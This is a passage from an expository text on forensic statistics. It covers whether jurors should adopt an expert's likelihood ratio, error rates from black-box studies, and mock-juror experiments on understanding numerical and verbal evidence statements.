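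PCAST cites an FBI review in which DNA tests showed that 11 percent of hairs that examiners had matched under a microscope came from different people. A court needs to know how often examiners match hairs from different people, but the 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong. That share depends on the prior odds, meaning how many of the suspects had really left the hairs, so it cannot be applied to another case.

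Morrison, Kaye and colleagues (2016), in *A comment on the PCAST report*, welcomed the demand for testing under casework conditions but objected to sorting the evidence into matches and non-matches first. Besides creating a cliff edge, this discards information about the pair in question. An overall error rate also hides how clear the mark was. Suppose a black-box study finds these results:

| Marks | Identified, same source | Identified, different source | LR of an identification |
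|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,500 of 5,000 | 2 of 5,000 | 2,250 |
| Smudged | 600 of 1,000 | 8 of 1,000 | 75 |
| All | 5,100 of 6,000 | 10 of 6,000 | 510 |

An examiner who reports the overall rates overstates the evidence nearly sevenfold when the mark is smudged and understates it when the mark is clear.

Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US*, went further and called it misconceived to report an error rate to a court at all. In their view, an LR that favours a false proposition is misleading but not wrong, just as rain does not prove that a forecaster was wrong to give an 80 percent chance of sun. They add that examiners learn from each test, so an old error rate may not describe their present work. They would rather have examiners state the weight of evidence for known pairs and use the results to calibrate their judgement.

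This is a better kind of test, but it still depends on counting outcomes. If only half the days that a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of sun turn out sunny, the forecasts are unreliable. An examiner's past errors are also some guide to present ones until new results replace them. PCAST can fairly answer that it uses measured error rates, whereas few examiners have tested their own LRs on known pairs. In its report, PCAST also allows experts to state the strength of a match based on the features in the case, where data support it.

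Separating clear marks from smudged ones, as in the table, recovers some of the lost information, but each smaller group contains fewer mistakes to count. Two false identifications in 5,000 are compatible with a true rate of 1 in 700 or 1 in 20,000. A calibrated statistical model avoids dividing the data so finely, so there is good reason to prefer its LRs for voices or glass when a laboratory has tested the model under similar conditions. If a footwear examiner has never assigned LRs to known pairs, a measured error rate is better evidence of what an identification is worth than the examiner's personal estimate that the LR is 80.

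## Whether a fact-finder should take over the expert's number

Suppose the footwear examiner testifies that the findings have a likelihood ratio (LR) of 80, and a juror puts the prior odds at 1 to 1,000. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 0.08, but this combines the juror's prior odds with the examiner's LR, and the derivation of Bayes' rule assumes that every probability in it belongs to one person.

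### The hybrid equation

Lund and Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made this the central point of their 2017 paper. Bayes' rule gives the juror one equation and the examiner another:

$$\text{posterior odds}_{\text{juror}} = \text{prior odds}_{\text{juror}} \times LR_{\text{juror}}$$

$$\text{posterior odds}_{\text{expert}} = \text{prior odds}_{\text{expert}} \times LR_{\text{expert}}$$

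A juror who multiplies by the examiner's 80 is using a third equation, which Lund and Iyer call a hybrid:

$$\text{posterior odds}_{\text{juror}} = \text{prior odds}_{\text{juror}} \times LR_{\text{expert}}$$

They accept that an LR is the right measure of what evidence is worth to the person weighing it. But they object that nothing in Bayesian theory implies that one person should use another's LR, and they call a recommendation to do so "indefensible" under the theory its supporters cite.

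A juror who used to sell shoes might believe that half the shoes in the neighbourhood have this sole. If she saw the mark and the shoe, her LR would be 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Multiplying her prior odds by the examiner's LR of 80 instead would contradict her own probabilities. Hearing the examiner say that only one shoe in a hundred would agree might still make her less confident about the neighbourhood. Bayes' rule requires her to work out how much less, and the hybrid equation leaves out that step.

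Lund and Iyer accept that a juror may use the expert's LR if it is close enough to the one the juror would have reached. They expect this will often be so for good DNA samples from one or two people, where most reasonable analyses agree. In other cases, they want the expert to investigate how far the two LRs could differ. Gittelson and colleagues point out that Lund and Iyer's examples never do this, because they vary only the expert's models and leave the juror out. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone could measure the difference when no juror has stated an LR.

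### Whether anyone recommends it

Gittelson, Ian Evett and nine colleagues replied that Lund and Iyer had attacked a straw man. They agree that the hybrid is indefensible and that fact-finders must assign their own LR, and say that to their knowledge nobody has ever suggested otherwise. On their account, the expert states an LR, explains the propositions, data and methods behind it, and answers questions in cross-examination. The jury can then accept, reject or modify the number. Jurors may defer to the expert's greater knowledge, but they don't have to. Gittelson and colleagues add that few jurors think in odds, so the worry is more theoretical than practical.

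Lund and Iyer answered in 2022 by quoting wording that others had proposed for experts. In 1992 Bernard Robertson and G. A. Vignaux advised experts in paternity cases to tell the court that, however likely it thinks paternity is on the other evidence, "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson was later one of the eleven who said nobody had suggested that fact-finders should take over the expert's number. A 2018 article by Alex Biedermann and two co-authors proposed similar wording for handwriting evidence, ending "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand".

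More often, writers imply the hybrid by not saying whose LR they mean. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* tells pathologists to supply the LR and says that the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by that LR, without mentioning that the juror might have a different one. Lund and Iyer compare this to telling people that they need coffee and that your job is to make it, then bringing them a cup and expecting them to go and make their own.

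The quotations show that the criticized view had in fact been put forward, and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* still used the hybrid form in 2025. Gittelson and colleagues are right that a jury can reject any testimony. But an expert who says "my evidence multiplies your odds by 80" is telling jurors what their own LR should be, and their freedom to disbelieve the expert does not make that advice correct.

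Morrison (2017), responding to a press release about Lund and Iyer's paper, also accused them of attacking a straw man, but a different one. He objected to the claim that LRs must rest on an expert's personal beliefs, since many statisticians calculate them from measurements and models. Gittelson and colleagues cite him as an ally, but they say that an LR describes the expert's state of knowledge, and they defend LRs that rest on judgement.

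### Attempts to prove the transfer

One group of defenders, led by the statistician Colin Aitken, appealed to Good's theorem. Lund and Iyer reply that the theorem concerns a single judge's own probabilities.

Aitken and Anders Nordgaard offered a more relevant argument in 2018, which Lund and Iyer reproduce. Imagine someone who knows everything that the juror and the expert know between them. Write J for the juror's background information and X for the expert's. This well-informed person's posterior odds are

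$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E, J, X)}{P(H_2 \mid E, J, X)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1, J, X)}{P(E \mid H_2, J, X)} \times \frac{P(H_1 \mid J, X)}{P(H_2 \mid J, X)}$$

Now suppose that what only the juror knows makes no difference to the probability of the findings under either proposition, and that what only the expert knows makes no difference to the prior odds. Then J can drop out of the LR, and X can drop out of the prior odds:

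$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E, J, X)}{P(H_2 \mid E, J, X)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1, X)}{P(E \mid H_2, X)} \times \frac{P(H_1 \mid J)}{P(H_2 \mid J)}$$

The right-hand side is the expert's LR multiplied by the juror's prior odds, so the hybrid would give the juror the same answer that a person with all the information would reach. Aitken and Nordgaard call the hybrid an excellent way to pass information to a decision-maker.

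They justified dropping J by saying that the findings are independent of what only the juror knows. Lund and Iyer reply that this is not enough, because two independent things can become dependent once you learn a third. Two fair coin tosses are independent, for example, but if you learn that the coins show the same face, you can work out one result from the other. The equation requires the findings to be independent of what only the juror knows, given both the proposition and the expert's information. Lund and Iyer remark that simply assuming this amounts to assuming that the hybrid works.

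That is a little harsh, because a court can consider whether the assumption holds in a given case. The neighbour's account of someone climbing the fence has no bearing on how common a sole is, so a juror who has heard it can safely leave it out of the LR. The neighbour's statement that the burglar was a young man is relevant if young men favour that sole, which is why the juror who combined it with the examiner's LR of 80 reached odds four times too high.

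Lund and Iyer's other objection is more serious. The equations treat a probability as depending only on the information, not on who holds it. But the three people who watched the same eight coin tosses disagreed about the next one, and an expert's LR also depends on modelling choices, such as the curve for window glass, as well as on facts. To use Aitken and Nordgaard's equation, a juror has to treat the expert's choice of curve as something the expert knows.

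### The report as a finding

The juror does learn from the testimony that this examiner compared the shoe with the mark and made this statement. Lund and Iyer propose that jurors treat the statement as a finding like any other. The juror asks how probable it was that the examiner would say this if the defendant's shoe made the mark, and how probable if another shoe did. The ratio of the two answers is the juror's own LR, and Bayes' rule applies to it without any hybrid. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti called this kind of opinion "subjective squared", since it is one person's judgement of another's.

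The calculation is easiest when the examiner says only "identified". Let p be the rate at which the examiner identifies pairs from the same source, and q the rate for pairs from different sources. Suppose the juror knows nothing about these rates except that p is larger than q, and considers all such values of p and q equally likely. The average value of p is then 2/3 and the average value of q is 1/3, so the juror's LR for "identified" is 2, however certain the examiner sounds.

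Test results change this. Suppose the examiner identified 95 percent of the same-source pairs in a test and 5 percent of the different-source pairs. With a very large test, the juror's LR approaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. With a smaller test, the juror should allow for luck. In a simplified calculation, the juror starts by treating all values of p and q as equally likely, without requiring p to be larger than q. If the test had 20 pairs of each kind, the examiner identified 19 same-source pairs and 1 different-source pair. The chance of an identification next time is then (19 + 1)/(20 + 2) for a same-source pair and (1 + 1)/(20 + 2) for a different-source pair, so the juror's LR is 10.

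| Tests of each kind | Identified, same source | Identified, different source | Juror's LR for "identified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 18.6 |

Even a flawless record supports only a limited LR. If the examiner identified all 100 same-source pairs and none of the 100 different-source pairs, the same method gives an LR of 101. A juror relying only on the record would need about a million different-source tests without a mistake before giving any report an LR of a million.

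The same reasoning applies when the expert reports a number. Lund and Iyer imagine a recipient who hears an LR for glass fragments but does not know what numbers the expert's method usually produces. The recipient assumes that the logarithms of the reported LRs follow a normal curve under each proposition, but is very unsure where the curves lie or how wide they are. With their figures, no reported LR could multiply the recipient's odds by more than 2. The multiplier is largest at a reported LR of about 3 million and falls for larger LRs, as a side effect of the curves they chose.

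They then supply test results in which same-source pairs typically received LRs of about 3,000 and different-source pairs about 1/270,000. With enough of these tests, the recipient would treat a reported LR of 80 as about 230, and a reported LR of one million as about 530,000. The testing makes the recipient trust the expert much more, but it never leads the recipient to adopt the expert's exact number, because the recipient uses the test results to judge how much weight each reported number deserves.

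Some firearms researchers already work this way. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* uses examiners' test results to calculate an LR for each decision, including "inconclusive", and multiplies the odds by that LR. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* also starts from such results.

But a juror who adopts one of these ratios is also taking over someone else's number. The tests may have used cleaner bullets or better examiners than the case did, so someone has to judge how far the results apply to it. Lund and Iyer accept that this judgement is personal, which is why they want the expert to show the court the data itself.

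### When taking over the number is correct

Treating the report as a finding also shows when a juror may simply multiply by the examiner's LR. Let R be the report that the LR is r, and let K be everything else the juror knows. By Bayes' rule, with every probability the juror's own,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid R, K)}{P(H_2 \mid R, K)} = \frac{P(R \mid H_1, K)}{P(R \mid H_2, K)} \times \frac{P(H_1 \mid K)}{P(H_2 \mid K)}$$

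Three conditions turn the ratio in the middle into r:

- **Shared propositions.** The juror and the examiner mean the same thing by H1 and H2, including which other shoes could have made the mark.
- **Calibration.** The juror believes that, in cases like this one, the examiner reports an LR of r exactly r times as often when H1 is true as when H2 is true.
- **No overlap.** Once the truth of the proposition is fixed, nothing else the juror knows changes the probability of the report.

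Under the last condition, the juror can drop K from the middle ratio, leaving P(R | H1)/P(R | H2), which equals r by calibration. The posterior odds are then the juror's prior odds multiplied by the examiner's LR, so for such a juror the hybrid equation follows from Bayes' rule.

Long before the forensic dispute, *Combining Expert Judgments*, a management science paper, proved a related theorem. Under this theorem, a decision-maker who consults one calibrated expert about an uncertain quantity should multiply their own prior probabilities by the expert's probabilities.

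Lund and Iyer say that the juror's LR would equal the expert's only by an extraordinary coincidence, since the juror would have to extract every modelling assumption from the testimony and accept it as true. The conditions above are less demanding. A juror can doubt that window glass follows a normal curve, or not know what a normal curve is, and still believe that when this laboratory reports an LR of 80, the evidence is worth 80. The juror needs only confidence in the laboratory's results, which tests on known pairs can provide. Morrison similarly argues that tested performance under the conditions of the case justifies a jury in relying on the number.

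But each condition can fail. Morrison gives an example in which the expert and the jury have different propositions in mind. A witness saw a blond offender, and the suspect is blond. If the expert calculated how common blond hair is in Beijing and the jury assumes the figure is for Stockholm, the LR will badly mislead the jury. Morrison wants the expert to say which population they used, so that jurors can decide whether it is the right one.

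Calibration depends on what counts as a case like this one. In the earlier black-box example, an examiner who reported the overall LR of 510 for every identification would be perfectly calibrated over the whole study, but a juror who could see the mark was smudged should still use 75.

Overlap is the hardest condition for a juror to check. An examiner who has read the neighbour's statement may report a higher LR because of it, and a juror who has also heard the neighbour then counts that evidence twice. Evidence from two honest, calibrated experts can also overlap, for example if one reports on the sole pattern and the other on the size, and the maker sold that sole in only a few sizes.

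Morrison suggests that a jury use a more conservative value than the one reported if it thinks the method's performance is fair but not good. He adds that juries can do this with any testimony, including an examiner's claim to be 100 percent certain. The program that reported 1,000 when its tests supported 30 shows how large the correction may need to be. A jury would have to see the test results to make that correction.

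### Two experts and one mark

Suppose the defence calls its own examiner, who studies the same mark and the same shoe and reports an LR of 20. The hybrid equation then gives the juror two answers. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, the prosecution's LR of 80 gives a probability of 7.4 percent, and the defence's gives 2 percent. The juror can't multiply the odds by both LRs, because the combined LR of 1,600 would count the same mark twice. Lund and Iyer point out that the juror has to form an LR from the two reports together, and argue that the juror should form their own LR even when there is only one expert.

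Statisticians were studying how to learn from other people's probabilities long before this dispute. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) treats mutually inconsistent probability statements as imperfect measurements, and in one of its approaches an outside observer updates on them as data. In 1980 Simon French wrote about how to update a belief after hearing someone else's opinion. In this literature, whoever hears the opinions has to consider how reliable each source is and how far the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

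A simple model shows how this works with the two examiners. Suppose both are calibrated and equally good, and the logarithms of their LRs follow normal curves of the kind that Turing described, in which the average determines the spread. Let ρ be the correlation between the two logarithms among marks for which the same proposition is true. It is near 0 if the examiners' errors have nothing in common and near 1 if they nearly always err together. If they report r₁ and r₂, the juror's LR is given by

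$$\ln LR_{\text{juror}} = \frac{\ln r_1 + \ln r_2}{1 + \rho}$$

| Correlation between the examiners | Juror's LR after reports of 80 and 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 60 |
| close to 1 | about 40 |

With no correlation, the reports count as separate findings and their LRs multiply. If the examiners nearly always err together, the second opinion adds little, and the juror should settle on a value between the two. Examiners who had the same training and look at the same mark probably belong near the bottom of the table. But at a correlation of 0.5, two reports that each support H1 are stronger together than either is alone, even though the experts disagree about the number.

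No juror will do this arithmetic, and few courts could find a value for ρ. Morrison makes the more practical suggestion of asking why the experts differ. If both used data and a stated model, the court can see whether they chose different populations or samples. If it finds no flaw in either, the jury can put more trust in the system that performed better in tests under the conditions of the case. This is good advice where such tests exist, but when two examiners have each judged the probabilities from experience, the court has little to examine.

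### What a track record leaves out

If jurors are to judge reports by the examiner's record, they need the right part of the record. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that a pair of error rates is too little, and that experts should give the court the full table of conclusions for same-source and different-source pairs. They compare two invented methods:

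| Method and pairs | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method A, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Both methods wrongly identify 1 percent of different-source pairs and wrongly exclude 1 percent of same-source pairs. But an "inconclusive" result has an LR of 1/4 under method A, which supports different sources, and 4 under method B, which supports the same source. A juror who knew only the error rates would probably ignore an inconclusive result. Swofford and colleagues add that a method's record applies only if the examiner followed the method, so the court has to check that too.

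Biedermann (2024), in *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, objects that a juror who weighs only the word "identification" ignores what the examiner saw. The juror would give the same likelihood ratio to an identification based on a shoe sole that half the town wears as to one based on a sole that almost nobody wears. Biedermann calls this "feature agnosticism". He prefers a formula that Thompson, Taroni and Aitken published for DNA in 2003. It combines how rare the features are with the probability that the examiner reports agreement when there is none.

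Applying their approach to the shoe mark shows when the objection matters. Suppose the examiner always reports agreement when the shoe and mark agree, and mistakenly reports it in 2 percent of cases when they do not. If the defendant's shoe made the mark, the probability of a report of agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.804. If another shoe made it, and one shoe in 100 would agree, the probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03. The LR of the report is about 27.

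| Share of other shoes that would agree | LR with no false reports | LR with 2% false reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 27 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 | 40 |

When a sole is common, the examiner's mistakes add little to the denominator, and a juror who looked only at the examiner's record would badly overrate the report. Mistakes account for nearly all of the denominator when the sole is very rare, so a juror who looked only at the rarity would overrate the report two-hundredfold. Biedermann is therefore right that the features belong in the calculation, but they make little difference once they are rarer than the examiner's mistakes.

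Biedermann wants the 2 percent to be an assessment for the case at hand that accounts for the quality of the mark and the examiner's skill. That would be more relevant than an average from a black-box study, but the juror would again have to rely on an expert's judgement to get it.

Lund and Iyer draw a more radical conclusion from treating reports as findings. They say a Bayesian juror can work equally well with numerical LRs, verbal scales, categorical conclusions or arbitrary units, and that experts should use whichever form has performed best in tests. The forms are equally usable if the juror has a large record for every possible report. But a program that reports LRs to three figures may never have reported 83.2 before, so the juror has to infer the weight of 83.2 from results for nearby values. Checking whether a scale is calibrated is much easier than learning what an arbitrary one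 means. Categories are easier to test, but they lose information about the mark.

### What the expert should report by default

Both sides agree that the juror's equation should use the juror's own LR, and that experts should explain the assumptions and data behind any number they report. Gittelson and colleagues say that the value of the evidence is logically an LR, but that how to communicate it is open for discussion. Lund and Iyer accept the LR as one possible communication tool.

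They still disagree about what an expert should normally present to the court. Gittelson and colleagues want the expert's LR to be the standard summary, with supporting information. Lund and Iyer want experts to lead with how the method performs in similar cases and with the range of LRs from the pool of plausible models, because they think no expertise singles out one model in that pool. They say they have found no reason to presume that the expert's LR is better than a juror's unquantified impression after hearing the underlying information explained well. Whether it is better depends partly on how well people understand such information, which only experiments can settle.

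Gittelson and colleagues also claim that Lund and Iyer's proposal is already normal practice. Cross-examination can bring out an expert's assumptions, but it cannot supply test results if no testing was done, and Morrison complains that untested opinion is still much too common in court.

Morrison also thinks that the range of plausible models matters less to a court than Lund and Iyer suppose. He argues that before admitting an expert's system, a judge needs to know whether it has performed well enough under similar conditions, and that it is irrelevant whether another model would do better. This is convincing for evidence like that in the tests, but less so for very unusual glass. A test on ordinary glass would include hardly any pairs like it, so the normal and thick-tailed curves could both pass. For such glass, the court should hear the LR from each curve.

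Performance data alone are not enough to assess the largest LRs for single-source DNA, because the case for them comes from genetic theory, which a juror can hardly apply without the expert. For glass or voices, a laboratory that has tested its system can report the test results with its LR, and a juror who finds them convincing has good reason to multiply the prior odds by that LR. An examiner who has never compared shoes and marks of known origin cannot give the juror that reason. If such an examiner reports an LR of 80, a juror who knows only that examiners tend to be right should multiply by something closer to 2.

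## What people do with the likelihood ratios they are given

Suppose a juror puts the odds that the defendant's shoe made the mark at 1 to 1,000, hears the examiner report a likelihood ratio (LR) of 80, and then puts the odds at 1 to 100. The odds have risen tenfold, so the juror has treated the findings as if their LR were 10. This figure, the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, is the juror's effective likelihood ratio. Psychologists calculate it by asking mock jurors how probable a proposition is before and after an expert testifies.

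In 2025 Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers, seven of them their own, whose experiments gave people numerical LRs. They looked for three signs of understanding. People show sensitivity if they give more weight to a larger LR than to a smaller one. They show orthodoxy if their effective LR is close to the one the expert reported. They show coherence, a term statisticians use in a stricter sense, if they avoid logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

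### Whether a larger number counts for more

Eleven of the papers tested sensitivity, and nearly all found it, whether the expert used likelihood ratios, random-match probabilities or words. But most experimenters compared only two values, such as 100 and one million, so they could not tell how people treat the values in between.

In the few studies that tried more values, larger LRs did not always have a larger effect. In 2013 the psychologist Kristy Martire and four colleagues gave mock jurors LRs of 4.5, 450 and 495,000 for a shoe mark. The median effective LR was higher for 450 than for 4.5, but no higher for 495,000 than for 450. Thompson called these results "a little disturbing" in *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers. In 2023 Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen tried five values. People who heard 5 or 55 ended up about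 equally confident. Those who heard 550, 5,500 or 550,000 were more confident, but about as confident as one another.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that people have only two responses, a low one and a high one, and switch from one to the other somewhere between LRs of 100 and 450. If so, people respond the same way to all LRs above that range. One experiment found no difference between responses to an LR of 5,500 and an LR of 5.5 million. For a juror who starts at odds of 1 to 100,000, the first should give a probability of about 5 percent and the second about 98 percent.

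The threshold is a guess fitted to several studies after the fact, and some results do not fit it. Koehler found in 1996 that people treated 100 and 1,000 alike, although the threshold should lie between them. People can also tell 100,000 from 10 million when they see both statements and only have to choose the stronger. Even then, 18 percent of those comparing random-match probabilities thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger evidence than 1 in 10 million.

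### How far beliefs move

Nine papers tested orthodoxy, which is whether the effective LR matches the LR the expert reported. With one possible exception, the average effective LR was weaker than the reported one, usually by a wide margin. A reported LR of one million often produced a median effective LR below ten. Bali, Martire and Edmond found in 2021 that an LR of 100 also produced a median below ten, and that the result changed little when the expert gave a random-match probability or a phrase instead.

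Kaye's suggestion of showing jurors a chart of priors and posteriors did not help either. Nance and Morris gave mock jurors an LR of 25, and the median effective LR was between 4.5 and 9.0 without a chart and between 4.1 and 5.4 with one. In a second experiment with an LR of at least 4,000, the median was 7.0 either way. The possible exception is a 2016 pilot study in which the median effective LR had the right order of magnitude when people also saw a verbal scale. But participants gave their priors and posteriors on scales that did not match, and Morrison and colleagues could not understand how the effective LRs had been calculated.

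The way experimenters ask the question affects the answer. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) asked 541 American adults online to judge an invented sexual assault case. Someone had seen the suspect nearby, but he had an alibi and did not fit the victim's description. Participants first read that the laboratory had compared either his DNA with DNA from a bathroom tap or his shoe with a print on the waxed floor, and that the result was inconclusive. Only 3.6 percent voted to convict. They then read a version in which the expert found agreement and gave its strength as a random-match probability, an LR or a phrase. The numbers corresponded to an LR of either 100 or one million. This time, 24 percent of those given DNA evidence voted to convict, compared with 10 percent of those given shoeprint evidence.

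About half of the participants stated the odds of guilt as their own numbers. The others chose from 17 statements ranging from "impossible" to "certain", with each step changing the odds about tenfold. People who wrote their own odds had a median effective LR of 1.5. Those who chose statements moved up about two steps for the DNA and one for the shoeprint, equivalent to effective LRs of about 100 and 10.

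Thompson and Newman think the ladder is the more accurate measure, because people find it hard to come up with very large numbers. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people pick a place on the ladder without much regard for the number there. If the top rung were labeled a billion instead of 10 million, the same people might still choose it. With percentages, someone who answers in whole numbers from 1 to 99 can't have an effective LR above 9,801, however much they trust the expert.

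So nobody knows how much weight people give an LR in absolute terms. Comparisons between kinds of evidence are more reliable. People gave DNA more weight than a shoeprint on both measures, even when the expert's numbers were the same.

### An explanation on video

Nearly all of the experiments used written testimony, and the expert did not explain what an LR means. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, made a video of an expert testifying about whether the speaker on a recording was the suspect. Some participants heard an LR of 30 and others an LR of 3,000. The experimenters also varied the case so that some participants would start with higher prior odds than others. For some participants, the expert explained LRs and how to use one to update prior odds.

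People gave more weight to 3,000 than to 30, but most had an effective LR below the number they heard. It was harder to tell how many had reasoned correctly, because many participants started at even odds. Someone who starts at 1 to 1 and hears an LR of 30 should end at 30 to 1. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy, taking the LR for the posterior odds, also ends at 30 to 1. Leaving out people with even prior odds gives these results, as the review reports them:

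| | Heard the explanation (232 people) | Did not hear it (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.7%) |
| Committed the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

Thompson and colleagues did not find this convincing evidence that the explanation helped. Nine people are too few for a reliable comparison of the two groups, and more than four in five people in each group did neither of the things in the table.

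A better explanation might work. The expert's example used an LR of 4, so participants had to apply the lesson to a different number. The explanation's first example also started from even prior odds, which may have taught some people the fallacy. Still, Lund and Iyer object to telling jurors to multiply their prior odds by the expert's LR, and hardly anyone in this experiment did so, even after the expert explained how.

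### Words in place of numbers

Several forensic organizations recommend that experts choose a phrase from a fixed scale, to use either with the number or instead of it. The scale below, which Morrison and colleagues adapted from a European guideline, has two kinds of wording.

| LR | Support for H1 relative to H2 | How probable the findings are |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Weak | Slightly more probable if H1 is true |
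| 10 to 100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong | Far more probable |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

Under the guideline, experts should assign the number first and then look up the phrase. If the LR is below 1, the expert inverts it and swaps the propositions. Morrison and colleagues do not count the middle column as a way of expressing an LR, because it does not compare how probable the findings are under each proposition. The right-hand column does make that comparison, but none of the 17 papers tested it.

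The boundaries are arbitrary. On this scale, the shoe mark's LR of 80 is "moderate" support, but *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* points out that a scale for Bayes factors calls anything from 30 to 100 "very strong evidence", and that Britain's forensic regulator uses "much more probable" for LRs between 100 and 1,000. A single phrase can also cover evidence of very different strength. If a juror starts at odds of 1 to 100,000, "very strong" support on the first scale could mean a probability of 9 percent or 91 percent.

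Words also cause trouble at the bottom of the scale. A juror who hears that the findings offer weak support for the proposition that the defendant's shoe made the mark should become slightly more confident that it did. Many people become less confident, which psychologists call the weak-evidence effect. Martire and three colleagues measured it in 2014 for weakly incriminating evidence:

| What the expert gave | People who showed the weak-evidence effect |
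|---|---|
| A phrase | 64% |
| A phrase and the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| A cross on a line between the two propositions | 38% |
| A number | 13% |

The effect may be partly rational, since a listener who expects a guilty person's shoe to produce strong evidence may count a weak result in the defendant's favour. But this reasoning applies equally to a low number, which few people treated that way, so the word "weak" must cause most of the effect. Showing people the whole scale helped because it made clear that "weak" still favoured the prosecution, but it did not bring their effective LRs closer to the right value than a number alone did.

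In Martire's 2013 experiments, the effect appeared when the evidence weakly favoured the prosecution but not when it weakly favoured the defence. It can also occur when the evidence is not described as weak. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 9.9 percent of people thought Kelly less likely to be guilty after hearing moderate evidence against him, compared with 3.7 percent after hearing very strong evidence, though some of them may not have been paying attention.

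### Comparing the formats

In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who stated their own odds gave more weight to stronger DNA evidence in every format, but they gave more weight to stronger shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a random-match probability. For the shoeprint, the average effective LR, after an adjustment for extreme answers, was 1.7 when the expert said that one pair of shoes in a hundred would make such a print, and 11 when the expert said one in a million. When the expert gave LRs instead, the averages were 4.4 for an LR of 100 and 1.3 for an LR of one million. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the larger LR led people to give the evidence more weight.

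Thompson and Newman suspect that a random-match probability such as "one in a million" sounds as if it came from a count of shoes, while a likelihood ratio such as "a million times more likely" sounds like an unsupported conclusion. An expert could test this by giving a likelihood ratio and describing the survey behind it. Random-match probabilities are in any case unsuitable for evidence such as glass or voices.

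The formats differ most in how often people seem to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, but the results depend heavily on how the experimenters looked for it:

| Test | LR | Random-match probability | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at least one of two fallacious statements (Thompson and Newman) | 86% | 78% | 26% |
| Accepted a fallacious statement (Bali and others, 2021) | 93% | 74% | 84% |
| Gave the answer the fallacy implies, without a prompt (Nance and Morris, 2002) | 8% | 2% | Not tested |

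Thompson and Newman asked people whether two fallacious statements, one expressed as odds and the other as a chance, were correct interpretations of the testimony. People who had heard an LR mostly accepted the statement about odds, and people who had heard a random-match probability mostly accepted the one about chance. They may have agreed because the statement sounded like the testimony, without noticing that it meant something different. Few people who had heard verbal testimony accepted the statements, perhaps because they sounded nothing like that testimony. The fallacy rate for verbal testimony was much higher in the 2021 experiment, so there is little reason to believe that words prevent the fallacy.

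In 1998 Taroni and Aitken showed extracts from real trial transcripts, some of them fallacious, to students and to people who worked in criminal justice. Students of forensic medicine accepted the fallacious extracts 69 percent of the time, students of forensic science 32 percent, and the professionals 15 percent.

Some experimenters have counted good reasoning as a fallacy. Van Straalen and colleagues gave people an LR of 5 million for a fingermark and asked whether there was more than a 50 percent chance that the mark was the suspect's. Between 40 and 42 percent said yes, and the researchers treated this as the prosecutor's fallacy because the expert had said nothing about that chance. But anyone who accepted the LR and had prior odds better than 1 to 5 million should have said yes, so it is more surprising that over half did not.

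The opposite mistake, the defence attorney's fallacy, is as common. People who make it treat a match as worthless because other people would match too. Nearly half of Thompson and Newman's participants accepted a statement of this kind. Of those who accepted only the defence statement, 3 percent voted to convict, compared with 32 percent of those who accepted only the prosecutor's statement. The fallacies may have changed their votes, or participants may have accepted whichever statement suited the verdict they already favoured. On average, participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7.

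Format may matter less when people see more than a sentence or two of testimony. Bali and Martire gave mock jurors a whole expert report and found no significant difference in its effect whether the conclusion was given as an LR, a random-match probability, a phrase or a categorical statement. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, takes this as a reason to use LRs, arguing that they were no harder to understand than the simpler alternatives. That goes a little far, because the experimenters asked how much weight people gave the report, and people can give equal weight to two conclusions they understand equally badly.

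### Misunderstanding or doubt

People may give LRs little weight because they do not understand them, or because they understand them but doubt the expert who reports them.

In Thompson and Newman's case there was good reason for doubt. The expert admitted in cross-examination that the laboratory could have made a mistake or that somebody could have planted the evidence, and that the figure covered only coincidence. Their model combines the three risks. Let f be the probability that somebody framed an innocent defendant, r the probability of a coincidental match, and e the probability that the laboratory reports a match when there is none. If a guilty defendant is certain to match, the LR of the expert's report is

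$$LR = \frac{1}{f + r(1-f) + e(1-r)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a juror puts the risk of a frame-up at 1 in 1,000 and the risk of a false report at 1 in 100. The table shows what the juror should make of the five LRs that Ribeiro and colleagues used:

| LR the expert reports | LR for this juror |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 55 | 35 |
| 550 | 78 |
| 5,500 | 90 |
| 550,000 | 91 |

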